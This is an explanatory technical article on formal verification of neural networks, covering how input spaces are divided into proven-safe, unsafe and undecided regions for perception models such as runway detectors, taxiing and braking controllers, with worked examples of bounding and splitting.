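# Dividing a neural network's input space into safe and unsafe regions

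## Why map the input space, and what the terms mean

A perception model is a neural network that takes in sensor data, such as a camera image, and describes the scene with outputs such as a label, a box around an object or an estimate of distance. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rule it then applies to a new image, so it is hard to say when a car or an aircraft should rely on the result.

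One approach treats every possible input as a point in a space. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel grey image is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The set of all such points is the network's input space. A region is any part of that space that someone can describe, such as a box, a cluster of similar images or all pictures taken in fog. Mapping the input space means marking the regions where the network works, where it fails, and where nobody yet knows whether it works.

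Suppose a small aircraft has a camera in its nose and a runway detector, a network that finds the runway in each picture during the approach. Scene parameters are physical quantities that describe the situation, as opposed to pixels. The two that affect the detector most are visibility, from 0 to 10 km, and sun angle, here the angle between the camera's line of sight and the sun. The detector works well in clear air with the sun behind the aircraft, and badly in fog. Its average accuracy is of little use to a pilot about to fly into fog, who needs to know at which visibilities and sun angles it stops working well.

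### The verification question

Mathematical work on the reliability of networks usually starts by asking whether a property holds for every input in a given set. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) states this question using a network, a precondition that picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition on the output. In the paper's toy example, two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and the output should never be negative. The postcondition describes a violation, a negative output, so the task is to search for an input that meets both conditions. The input (1, 0) does, so the property fails. If no such input existed, the property would hold for every input in the set. Testing alone could never establish this, because the set contains infinitely many inputs.

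A verifier is a program that carries out this search and either finds a violating input or proves that none exists. Each node in a typical network computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and passes it through a simple function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of the network is linear, so if we knew whether each node's sum was positive or negative, the question would reduce to a system of linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. A verifier can therefore guess the sign for one node, follow the consequences, and go back to try the other sign if it reaches a contradiction. With n nodes there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so it is important to avoid guessing where possible, and bounds on a node's sum often show that only one sign is possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues,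 2017) handled networks with 300 ReLU nodes in this way, about ten times the size that earlier methods could manage, with far fewer than 300 guesses nested at any one time.

The search can also run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which organisers run research groups' verifiers on shared problems, each with its own time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A verifier can still be useful if it sometimes gives no answer, but it is close to worthless if it sometimes "proves" false claims.

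The networks that Katz and colleagues examined have since become the field's standard test case. They come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

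Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier proved this for 41 of the networks and timed out on the other four. Another property allows only two advisories when the aircraft are well separated in height and the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier found an input on which the network's output differed from the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. A further property failed on 35 networks, but this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for. Deciding what counts as "correct" therefore took some judgement, even in this well-defined setting. The 2026 contest still includes 186 ACAS Xu problems and allows 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs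 took from seconds to days.

ACAS Xu networks are not perception models, though, and can be a misleading example. They have three advantages that networks with camera inputs lack: their inputs are already physical quantities, a person can describe in one sentence which encounters a property covers, and the old table provides answers to compare with.

### Why "every input" is the wrong set for a camera

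There is no formula for deciding which images contain a pedestrian. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), engineers at the car supplier Bosch, point out that the industry uses deep learning because nobody can specify a pedestrian "in all varieties" for a rule-based program. If a complete specification existed, it could be run as a program and the network would be unnecessary. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) treat the right answer as a function that models human perception. The network approximates this function from a finite set of labelled examples, so a verifier has nothing to check the network against for inputs between those examples.

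Researchers get round this by asking only whether the network gives the same label to every image close to one labelled image. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. This question has a definite answer, which is often no. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Huang and colleagues produced pictures that people would still plainly see as cars, but that a well-trained network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. They also note that resizing, cropping or a change of lighting can have the same effect, and that an image that causes one network to err often does the same to another with a different design.

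A local robustness proof covers a small region around one input, and the possible size of that region varies from point to point. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a point where the advice could change within a distance of 0.05, and another where it stayed fixed out to 0.1. Ladner and colleagues tested a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes and labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly. When every pixel value may shift by up to 2 steps out of 255, only 66.04% of the pictures have both a correct label and a proof that the label is stable. The verifier reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds for 658 of the 10,000 pictures. The proofs cover only the immediate surroundings of particular test pictures, so the space between them remains unverified.

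Most of the input space is not worth proving anything about. A 28 by 28 grey image with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and almost all of them look like television static. Nearly all the work of proving a property for every pixel array would go into inputs that no camera could produce. A single counterexample among those inputs would disprove the property, even though no flight would ever encounter it. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, call the part of the space that a sensor could actually deliver the feasible input space. Engineers care about this part, but nobody can describe it in terms of pixels.

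Even if someone got around both problems and ran the verifier on every feasible image, the result for a perception model would predictably be "violated". The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception systems built by machine learning "will never be perfect". Distant objects, darkness, rain and smoke make the signal ambiguous, and the training data have gaps. As Marzari and colleagues observe, a bare "unsafe" also does not distinguish a network that fails in one small region from one that fails across the input space. It therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between the two networks or decide when to switch one off.

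The National Academies report notes that formal methods cover only very restricted kinds of image change and do not extend to large networks, so "verification is forced to rely on testing". Elsewhere, the National Academies put verification "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models because researchers measure its progress on small image collections. They add that a change in the weather often cannot be written as a simple change to pixels.

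The 2026 contest suggests that this judgement mostly stands, with slight qualification. The problems that Ladner and colleagues list include a network with 138 million parameters, VGG-16, although some of the questions about it concern a change to a single pixel. The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO for 52-by-52-pixel pictures. The two vision transformers have two and three layers, and classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. One set of problems concerns whether an indoor robot's classifier can withstand a camera movement of roughly a hundredth of a millimetre. Large networks are no longer entirely excluded, but the regions that verifiers can handle on image networks are still tiny compared with anything a driver or pilot would recognise as a condition.

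### Safe, unsafe and undecided

A map divides the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided regions instead of giving a single yes-or-no answer. A safe region is one where the required property holds. An unsafe region is one where the property fails everywhere, or more often than a stated limit allows. An undecided region is one the method has not classified when it stops.

To classify a region, Marzari and colleagues arrange the network so that its output is at least zero exactly when the property holds, then compute the lowest and highest outputs over the region. If the lowest is at least zero, the region is safe. If the highest is below zero, the region is unsafe. Otherwise, they split the region and repeat the test on each piece. For one toy network with two inputs, the complete safe set consists of two rectangles. In one, the first input lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between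 0 and 1. In the other, the first is at most 0.24 and the second at most 0.49. Together they cover about 62% of the unit square. A plain verifier run on the whole square would return "violated".

Purity and coverage help in judging such a map. Purity is the share of a region's volume where the property holds, and coverage is the share of the truly safe set that the reported regions include. If a method returned only the larger rectangle, purity would be 100% and coverage about 81%.

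The label "safe" can rest on a proof or on a statistical estimate. If the lowest and highest outputs are guaranteed bounds, the label is proven for every point in the region. Marzari and colleagues instead estimate the two values from random samples, which takes much less computation, and their verdict holds for a stated fraction of the region with a stated confidence. Two maps can look identical but rest on different evidence, so a map is of little use without a note of the method used. "Undecided" describes the state of the analysis, and a longer run or a better method may move the border. Until then, the cautious course is to treat undecided regions as unsafe, although this means switching the system off in conditions where it might have worked.

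For the invented runway detector, suppose the operator accepts a miss on at most 1% of approaches. In test flights, the detector misses the runway on 0.1% of approaches when visibility is 4 km or more, and on 9.1% when it is lower. The clear-air region is therefore estimated to be safe and the fog region unsafe. Too few flights have had the sun within 10° of the camera's line of sight to judge that region, so it is undecided. A region is called unsafe because of its miss rate, not because the detector fails on every image in it. In the fog region, the detector still finds the runway on about ten out of eleven approaches.

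### What the network outputs and what is true

The set of images on which the detector outputs "runway" is called a preimage. It depends only on the network's weights, so a verifier can analyse it. It can differ from the set of images that actually show a runway, which depends on the world and can't be determined from the weights. A network that output "runway" for every image would be locally robust everywhere, but useless. Yang and Rinard make the same objection to robustness proofs in general. A stable output need not be correct, because a person has checked the label of only the image at the centre of each neighbourhood.

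Their own solution defines the true answer for an image through the states of the world that could have produced it. They specify a set of states, an observation process that determines which images each state can produce, and a function that gives the true answer for each state. Several states may produce the same image, so an image can have several possible true values. The error at an image x is the distance between the network's output f(x) and the farthest of these values.

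They tried this on an idealised road. A camera at a fixed height can shift sideways by up to 40 units either way (a unit is roughly 5 cm) and turn by up to 60° either way, and a network estimates both quantities from a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the rectangle of camera positions into 960,000 small cells. Each cell gives a range for the truth, from l to u.
2. For each cell, compute the range of values that every pixel can take. This gives a box in the input space that contains every image from that cell.
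3. Use a verifier's techniques to bound the network's output over the box, from l′ to u′.
4. The error in that cell can be at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

For example, if a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.5 and 10.4, the error in that cell cannot exceed 0.6.

The result is a map with a proven error bound for each cell. The error in sideways position is at most 12.66 units, or 15.8% of the full range, and it stays below 2.65 units over 99% of the rectangle. The error in angle is at most 7.13°. These limits partly reflect real errors. When Yang and Rinard ran the network on sample images, they saw errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°, and the network does perform badly in most of the regions with poor bounds. These regions are small, which a single worst-case figure would not show.

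The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors, for two scene parameters and a camera that a few matrices describe exactly. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems with few parameters and a precise model of the sensor, but most street scenes don't meet those conditions. They also know of no practical way to tell, when the network is in use, whether an arbitrary image is feasible. One can check whether the image falls inside one of the boxes, but the boxes also contain images that no camera position produces, so this shows only that a feasible image with a guaranteed answer lies nearby.

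### Volume and operating distribution

A region's size can be measured by its volume, which is the share of the input space it fills, or by its weight under the operating distribution, which is the share of real inputs that fall in it. The two measures can differ widely. Marzari and colleagues measure safe regions by volume. Huang and colleagues describe the traditional measure of a classifier as its risk, the probability of a mistake weighted by how often each input occurs. They instead use safety at a particular point, which does not depend on how often inputs occur.

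The runway detector shows how much the average miss rate depends on the weighting. If we leave out the undecided strip and assume that 90% of approaches take place in clear air and 10% in poor visibility, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%. This average just meets the detector's limit, but no approach carries a 1% risk, since the miss rate is 0.1% in clear air and 9.1% in poor visibility. Weighted by area, the average is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 9.1% = 3.7%, because visibility below 4 km takes up 40% of the map. If the operator moves the aircraft to a foggier airport, where half of all approaches take place in poor visibility, the miss rate in service rises to 4.6% without any change to the network.

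| How the two regions are weighted | Share in poor visibility | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches at the first airport | 10% | 1.0% |
| Area on the map | 40% | 3.7% |
| Approaches at the foggier airport | 50% | 4.6% |

An engineer can apply the rates for each region from one airport to the other, but only if conditions within each region are similar at both. If the second airport has thicker fog, with many approaches at 500 m visibility where the first had them at 3 km, then 9.1% is too optimistic and the region was too coarse.

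The hard region in this example is also the rare one, which reflects a real pattern. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases. This becomes a problem when rare cases become common, as when a hospital with a very different mix of patients adopts a system trained on images from a university hospital. Willers and colleagues add that nobody knows the true distribution of inputs on the road, that it changes as new vehicles appear, and that encountering the rare dangerous scenarios by chance would take an impractical number of driving hours. Any weighting by operating distribution is therefore an estimate, and it is least reliable for the rare inputs on which the network does worst.

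Volume can be measured without knowing the distribution, but in pixel space it means almost nothing, because a network could be correct on 99% of all possible pixel arrays and wrong on every photograph ever taken. Volume means more among scene parameters, though it still depends on how the axes are scaled. The poor-visibility region of the runway map fills 40% of the area when visibility is on a linear scale, but 80% when it is on a logarithmic scale from 100 m to 10 km.

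## Which coordinates the regions are drawn in

A region's meaning depends on the coordinates an engineer draws it in. A box in pixel space is a set of pictures in which each pixel's brightness stays between two values. A box in scene parameters is a set of situations, for example visibility of 4 to 6 km with the sun 30° to 40° away from the camera's line of sight. A pilot can act on the scene-parameter box but not the pixel box, while a verifier can use only the pixel box because the runway detector takes pixels as input, not visibility.

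Almost all the images in a large box in pixel space look like static. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification over such boxes always ends in a counterexample that experts reject as unrealistic. A small box around one recorded picture contains little besides that picture with faint noise added. Researchers have therefore tried three other kinds of coordinates: changes to a recorded picture, values inside the network, and scene parameters.

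### Changes to a recorded picture

An engineer can define a region as all the pictures made by altering one recorded picture in a given way, such as rotating it by up to 2° or changing its brightness by up to 100 steps. The region is then a curve through pixel space, and its coordinate is the angle or the change in brightness. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced VeriVis, a program that checks every picture on such a curve.

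Rotating a picture by every angle between −2° and 2° produces only finitely many different pictures, because pixel positions and brightness values are whole numbers, with brightness running from 0 to 255. Adding 3.2 to every brightness value gives the same picture, after rounding, as adding 3. In a rotation, each pixel moves along a circle around the centre, and its position is then rounded to the nearest point on the grid. For example, a pixel 100 columns to the right of the centre moves by 100 × sin c rows at angle c. It changes row when this product passes 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which happens at about 0.29°, 0.86° and 1.43°. The next change comes just after 2°, so the pixel takes only four positions between 0° and 2°. VeriVis collects the angles at which any pixel changes position, sorts them, and tests one rotation from each resulting interval. The picture stays the same within an interval,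 so these tests cover every angle in the range.

For rotations of up to 2° either way, Pei and colleagues count at most 95,496 cases for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. Brightness shifts of up to 100 steps need only 200 cases, and contrast changes between half and double need 32,512. These counts do not depend on the network, and VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it could examine networks far too large for the verifiers of 2017, as well as five commercial image-recognition services. Checking every rotation of one picture on VGG-19, a large image classifier, took about 12 minutes on a laptop.

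The argument applies to rotation done by software, which moves pixels around. A camera tilted by 1° records slightly different light at every pixel, so the resulting picture may not be on the list.

Pei and colleagues tested the classifier MobileNet on 100,000 pictures, using four of the checks that need the least computation, with three or four cases each. Depending on the check, only 28.5% to 34.6% of the pictures kept the same label in every case, although the network labels 70.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. The failures can also be hard to map. In one example, smoothing the picture caused errors at every strength above a threshold, which gives a clean border. The brightness shifts that caused errors followed no obvious pattern, so a border along that axis would have to enclose many small, separate regions.

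As with local robustness, each region is defined around a single photograph, and a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the region passes. Some conditions are also hard to describe as changes to a picture. Pei and colleagues imitated fog by laying a blurred mask over the image and found hundreds of errors that way, but a flat mask doesn't reproduce how real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

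### The values inside the network

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove statements about a whole class of images, such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". They studied a direct-perception network from Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and its orientation there. Their method has a second network learn the condition, in this example a strong right bend, instead of stating it in pixels.

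This second network, the characterizer, takes its input from a layer close to the output of the driving network, not from the image. It reads that layer's activations (an activation is the number that a node produces for a given input) and answers yes or no. People label the training images, and the characterizer has to reproduce all their labels. The verifier then checks whether any combination of activations in that layer makes the characterizer answer "bends right" while the remaining layers output "steer far left". If there is none, the property holds, and the verifier has only had to analyse the last few layers instead of also analysing the millions of nodes before them.

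A search over all conceivable activations would bring back the absurd counterexamples, so Cheng and colleagues restrict it to a polyhedron around the activations that occurred in training. The simplest version records the lowest and highest value of each node. This was often too loose, and they added the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring nodes. Suppose two nodes each range from 0 to 1 in training but never differ by more than 0.1. A box would admit the pair (0, 1), which never occurred, whereas the polyhedron excludes it and keeps only 19% of the box's area. While the car drives, a monitor checks that the current activations lie inside the polyhedron and raises a warning if they don't, since the proof no longer applies. (Other methods use rules over activations to draw the regions themselves, and a later section covers them.)

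Using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on in the same bends, which is a more likely mistake, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The method could not be applied to other conditions. A characterizer for "there is traffic in the next lane" was barely more accurate than random guessing, probably because the late layers keep only the information needed for the network's output. Regions drawn in these coordinates can therefore separate only inputs that the network still represents differently at that depth.

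The characterizer can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues claim the property only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image meets the condition but the characterizer fails to detect this, which leaves the image outside the proof. This figure can overstate how much the proof covers of the images that the property is about. If the road bends right in 20% of images and the characterizer misses one in twenty of those bends, γ is 1% and the property is claimed with probability 99%, but the proof leaves out 5% of the images with a right bend.

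### Scene parameters and a learned decoder

The characterizer attaches a condition to images but does not say what the right output is for each one. Yang and Rinard got the right answer from an exact model of the camera, which most scenes don't have. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, learn the model from examples. Their perception network estimates a car's distance to a lane marker, and the procedure is as follows:

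1. Choose the scene parameters. Here they are the distance d to the marker and the yaw angle θ, the angle between the car's heading and the line. A pair (d, θ) is a configuration.
2. Collect pictures with known configurations. Serrano and colleagues took 10,000 from a driving simulator and reduced each to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white.
3. Train a decoder G, a network that takes a configuration and produces the matching picture.
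4. Train the perception network P separately on the same pictures.
5. Feed the output of G into P. The joined network P(G(d, θ)) takes in two numbers and outputs one, an estimate of d.
6. Cut the configurations into boxes. For each box, ask a verifier whether |P(G(d, θ)) − d| stays below 0.25 m throughout.

The decoder makes each picture from a distance d, so the last step includes the correct distance for every picture, which was missing in pixel space. The verifier also works in two dimensions instead of 256. If a box fails, the verifier returns a configuration such as "2.9 m from the line, turned by 9°", which an engineer can understand without looking at the picture.

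The networks are tiny, with about 8,600 weights in total, going by their layer sizes. The decoder has two layers of 64 nodes and a final step that enlarges the result to 16 by 16 pixels, and the perception network has one layer of 64 nodes. Serrano and colleagues divided the range from 0.37 m to 3 m left of the marker, and about 11° of yaw, into 400 boxes of roughly 13 cm by 0.6° each. The verifier proved 218 of them (55%), found a counterexample in 56 and reached no verdict on 126. This took 208 hours, with up to five boxes running at a time. Failures lay close to the marker at negative yaw angles and far from it at positive ones.

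Pictures taken at the same distance and yaw can still differ. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added random gaps to the painted line and gave the decoder an extra input, a latent variable that came to control the gap's width during training. The verifier verified 89 of 242 boxes. These proofs are weak because the tolerance was 0.5 m and the distances spanned only 0.25 m, so a network that gave the same answer for every picture could have passed.

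### Taxiing and braking

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues applied the idea to TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) A camera on the wing of a Cessna takes pictures, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

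Sydney Katz and colleagues took their decoder from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from the training pictures. The generator receives p, θ and two latent variables, which represent features such as where the centreline's dashes fall in the view. Because their verifier could not handle the generator, they trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 nodes, to imitate it. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after noticing that the generator often made flawed pictures near the ends of the original range.

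Splitting p and θ into 128 ranges each gives 16,384 cells, whereas splitting each of the 128 pixels into just two ranges would give 2¹²⁸. For each cell, the verifier computes the lowest and highest steering angle over all pictures the generator can make, then uses the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could occupy a moment later. Repeating this shows whether any chain of cells leads off the runway. Because this checks the aircraft's path, a poor estimate from one picture does no harm if later steering corrects it. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the aircraft ends up in a small set of cells near the centreline within 16 seconds. The verifier could not decide the cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, and from most of these it probably does leave the runway.

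Part of the undecided area in such maps comes from loose bounds. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, bounded several steps of the taxiing problem at once instead of rounding up to whole cells after each step. The final set shrank from 661 cells to 240. (Their rerun of the older method took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle, not 16.)

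They also set a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle, using pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The map divides distance and speed into 10,000 cells. Simulation found a collision from 3,463 cells, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in the other 3,464. They worked backwards from the collision as well as forwards from the start, which took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. A cell counts as failed if any starting point in it leads to a collision, so failed cells may still contain safe starting points.

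The latent variables make these maps hard to read. In the braking problem, Cai and colleagues let four of them vary by ±0.01, but nobody can say which weather or lighting that range represents. A result such as "safe at 40 m and 10 m/s" therefore holds only under conditions that can't be identified. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a generator whose latents are physical quantities, such as the lighting, that the simulator records with each picture, so every side of a box has a physical meaning. On the colour version of the braking problem, they decided 82% of the cells in 550 hours with this generator, and nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. They had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one.

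### Generated pictures and camera pictures

All the proofs in scene parameters concern pictures that a decoder makes. They do not apply to camera pictures that the decoder cannot produce for any input, and a real camera may deliver some. The verifier may also check the network against a wrong label, for example if the decoder draws the line for d = 1.5 m where a real line at 1.7 m would appear. Cai and colleagues accept that safety with generated pictures does not guarantee safety in the real world, and defend the method as a step beyond simulation and testing. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the gap between the two kinds of safety is.

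The usual measurements compare pictures. A common one is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and falls as their edges and shapes stop matching.

| Map | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | Generator's SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane distance, Serrano and colleagues | 218 | 56 | 126 | 0.823 |
| Braking, grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 0.449 |
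| Braking, grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 0.449 |
| Braking, colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 0.823 |

The grey map is the only one with no undecided cells, but its generator has the worst score. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the GANs in the braking problem match the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. The grey map therefore fully describes how the car would behave with a camera that hardly resembles the simulated one. An engineer would have better reason to rely on the colour map, even with its undecided cells. The score for lane distance is also less impressive than it looks, because Serrano and colleagues measured it on the decoder's training pictures, whereas the braking scores come from pictures held back from training.

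Sydney Katz and colleagues measure how far each training picture is from the nearest picture the generator can make for the same position and heading. A verifier can find this distance by solving a minimisation problem. The generator's recall is the share of training pictures for which the distance is within a chosen limit. Recall was clearly lower for an alternative version of their simplified generator that only made pictures of the stretches between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that version would have left out every view of a dash.

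A distance of this kind could in principle close the gap. If every camera picture of a situation lies within distance r of some generated picture of the same situation, and the verifier proves the property for everything within r of the generated pictures, then the property also holds for the camera pictures. None of these studies does this, and Sydney Katz and colleagues leave the combination of scene changes with pixel noise to future work. One obstacle is that a value of r measured on a finite sample is not guaranteed to hold for unrecorded pictures. Another is that r would have to be large. The best colour generator for braking has a typical pixel error of several per cent of the brightness range, whereas the robustness proofs in the 2026 verification contest are already difficult for shifts of under 1%.

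Pixel distance may be the wrong measure, because a large difference in the sky can leave the steering unchanged while a small one on the lane marker alters it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares generated and original pictures by their pixels, the controller's action, and the path the vehicle then takes. Its decoder has no latent variables and makes exactly one picture per state. On four test problems, its paths were between 1.2 and 50 times closer to the original system's than a GAN's were. Because each state has only one picture, however, the proofs don't cover variation in lighting or background. The paper leaves a statistical bound on the difference between the two paths to future work. One candidate tool is conformal prediction, a way of attaching error margins to a model's outputs. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of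 Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to systems of this type.

So far, only measurements support the link. Akinwande and colleagues write that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The "original" pictures in the lane, taxiing and braking studies also come from simulators, so the scores compare the generator with a simulator rather than with a real camera. Cheng and colleagues avoid both the generator and the simulator by building their polyhedron from recorded motorway images, but they no longer know the true answer exactly and depend on the characterizer instead.

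The gap matters more for proofs than for failures. An engineer can check a counterexample by putting a real car 2.9 m from a real line, turning it by 9° and seeing whether the network errs there too. No single test can confirm a box that the verifier has proved safe, because the proof covers every configuration in the box.

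## Proving regions safe by bounding and splitting

A program that sorts regions into safe and unsafe needs guaranteed bounds on the network's output, which it gets by building a simpler function that lies below the output everywhere in the region. Wherever the simpler function is positive, the network's output is positive too, so the program can trace the border of a safe region inside a box as well as judge the whole box. Splitting the box lets the program build a function that is closer to the network's output on each piece.

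### Approximating a preimage from inside and outside

Let f be a network, C a box of inputs, and O the set of acceptable outputs. The preimage of O within C is the set

f⁻¹(O) = {x in C : f(x) is in O},

which contains every input in the box that leads to an acceptable output. The methods below require O to be a polyhedron, a set that a list of linear inequalities describes. Most requirements on a classifier fit this form. For example, "the runway label wins" means that the runway score minus each other label's score is at least zero. The acceptable outputs must also be the same throughout C, so C has to be a region with a single right answer, unless a decoder supplies the true answer as in the previous section.

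The exact preimage is usually too complicated to compute, but a program can approximate it from inside or outside. An under-approximation lies inside the preimage, so if O is the set of acceptable outputs, every point in the under-approximation is safe. The program can also over-approximate the preimage of the unacceptable outputs. That set contains every unsafe input and may contain some safe ones, so every input outside it is safe. With either method, a loose approximation makes the region proved safe smaller but never adds an unsafe input to it.

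An inner and an outer approximation of the same safe set together divide the input space into three parts. The inner set is safe, everything outside the outer set is unsafe, and the region between them is undecided. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports both approximations for a two-input network that separates familiar inputs from outliers. The inner set covered about 90% of the inputs the network accepts as familiar and took 6.9 seconds to compute. The outer set was at most 10% too large and took 2.9 seconds.

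### Straight lines around a bent function

Let z be the weighted sum that a ReLU node computes, and suppose that it lies between l and u for all inputs in the region. If l is at least 0, the node always outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. The node is linear in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the node is unstable, meaning that its graph has a bend within the range, and the program encloses the graph between two straight lines:

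αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and the program can choose its slope α freely. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 3(z + 1)/4. Its largest error is at z = 0, where it gives 0.75 and the node outputs 0.

The program then uses these lines to bound the network's output in terms of its inputs. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's node values. To get a lower bound, the program replaces each node value with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result depends on the sums z in that layer, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's node values, so the program repeats the substitution until only the inputs x remain. It finds the limits l and u for each node with the same calculation, starting from that node's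 layer instead of the output.

The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the network's output in the box. The inputs in the box where a·x + b ≥ 0 lie on one side of a flat cut, and they all meet the requirement. If O has several inequalities, each gives a cut, and the inputs in the box that lie on the correct side of every cut form a polytope, a region with flat sides. This polytope is an under-approximation of the preimage. Upper bounds give an over-approximation in the same way.

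### One split by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a hidden layer of two nodes. One node computes z = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(z). The other outputs x₂ unchanged, since x₂ is never negative. The network's output is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0.5,

and an input is safe if f(x) ≥ 0. This output equals the larger of the two inputs minus 0.5, so the unsafe set is the quarter of the square in which both inputs are below 0.5. The program has to find this out from the bounds.

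Over the whole square, z ranges from −1 to 1, so its node is unstable. The lower line gives f(x) ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − 0.5. With α = 0 this becomes x₂ − 0.5, which proves the upper half of the square safe. Other values of α rotate the boundary of this region around the centre of the square, so the region proved safe is always exactly half the area. The upper line, (z + 1)/2, gives f(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is never negative on the square and so can't prove any region unsafe.

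We can split the square at x₁ = 0.5. In the right half, α = 1 gives f(x) ≥ x₁ − 0.5, which proves the entire half safe. In the left half, α = 0 proves every input with x₂ ≥ 0.5 safe. Across the left half, z ranges only from −1 to 0.5, so the upper line becomes (z + 1)/3 and f(x) is at most (2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1)/6. This bound is negative in a small triangle at the bottom left, so every input in the triangle is unsafe.

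The program could instead split on the unstable node. Where z ≥ 0, the node outputs exactly z and f(x) = x₁ − 0.5. Where z < 0, it outputs 0 and f(x) = x₂ − 0.5. Neither half needs an approximation, so one split completes the map.

| Step | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds over the whole square | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After a cut at x₁ = 0.5 | 75% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| After a split on the node instead | 75% | 25% | 0% |

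Further cuts parallel to the axes would shrink the undecided part but never remove it. The diagonal x₁ = x₂ runs through every box just below and to the left of the point (0.5, 0.5), no matter how small, so the node stays unstable there.

Splitting on inputs can work better than splitting on nodes, because one cut in the input space can make many nodes stable at once, whereas a node split directly fixes only one. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on an eight-input controller that guides an aircraft back into formation. Input cuts covered 94.5% of the preimage with two polytopes in 3.6 seconds, while node splits took 35 seconds and 226 polytopes to cover 75%. Node splits work better for images, because even one input cut per pixel produces far too many boxes.

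### Why an exact map is out of reach

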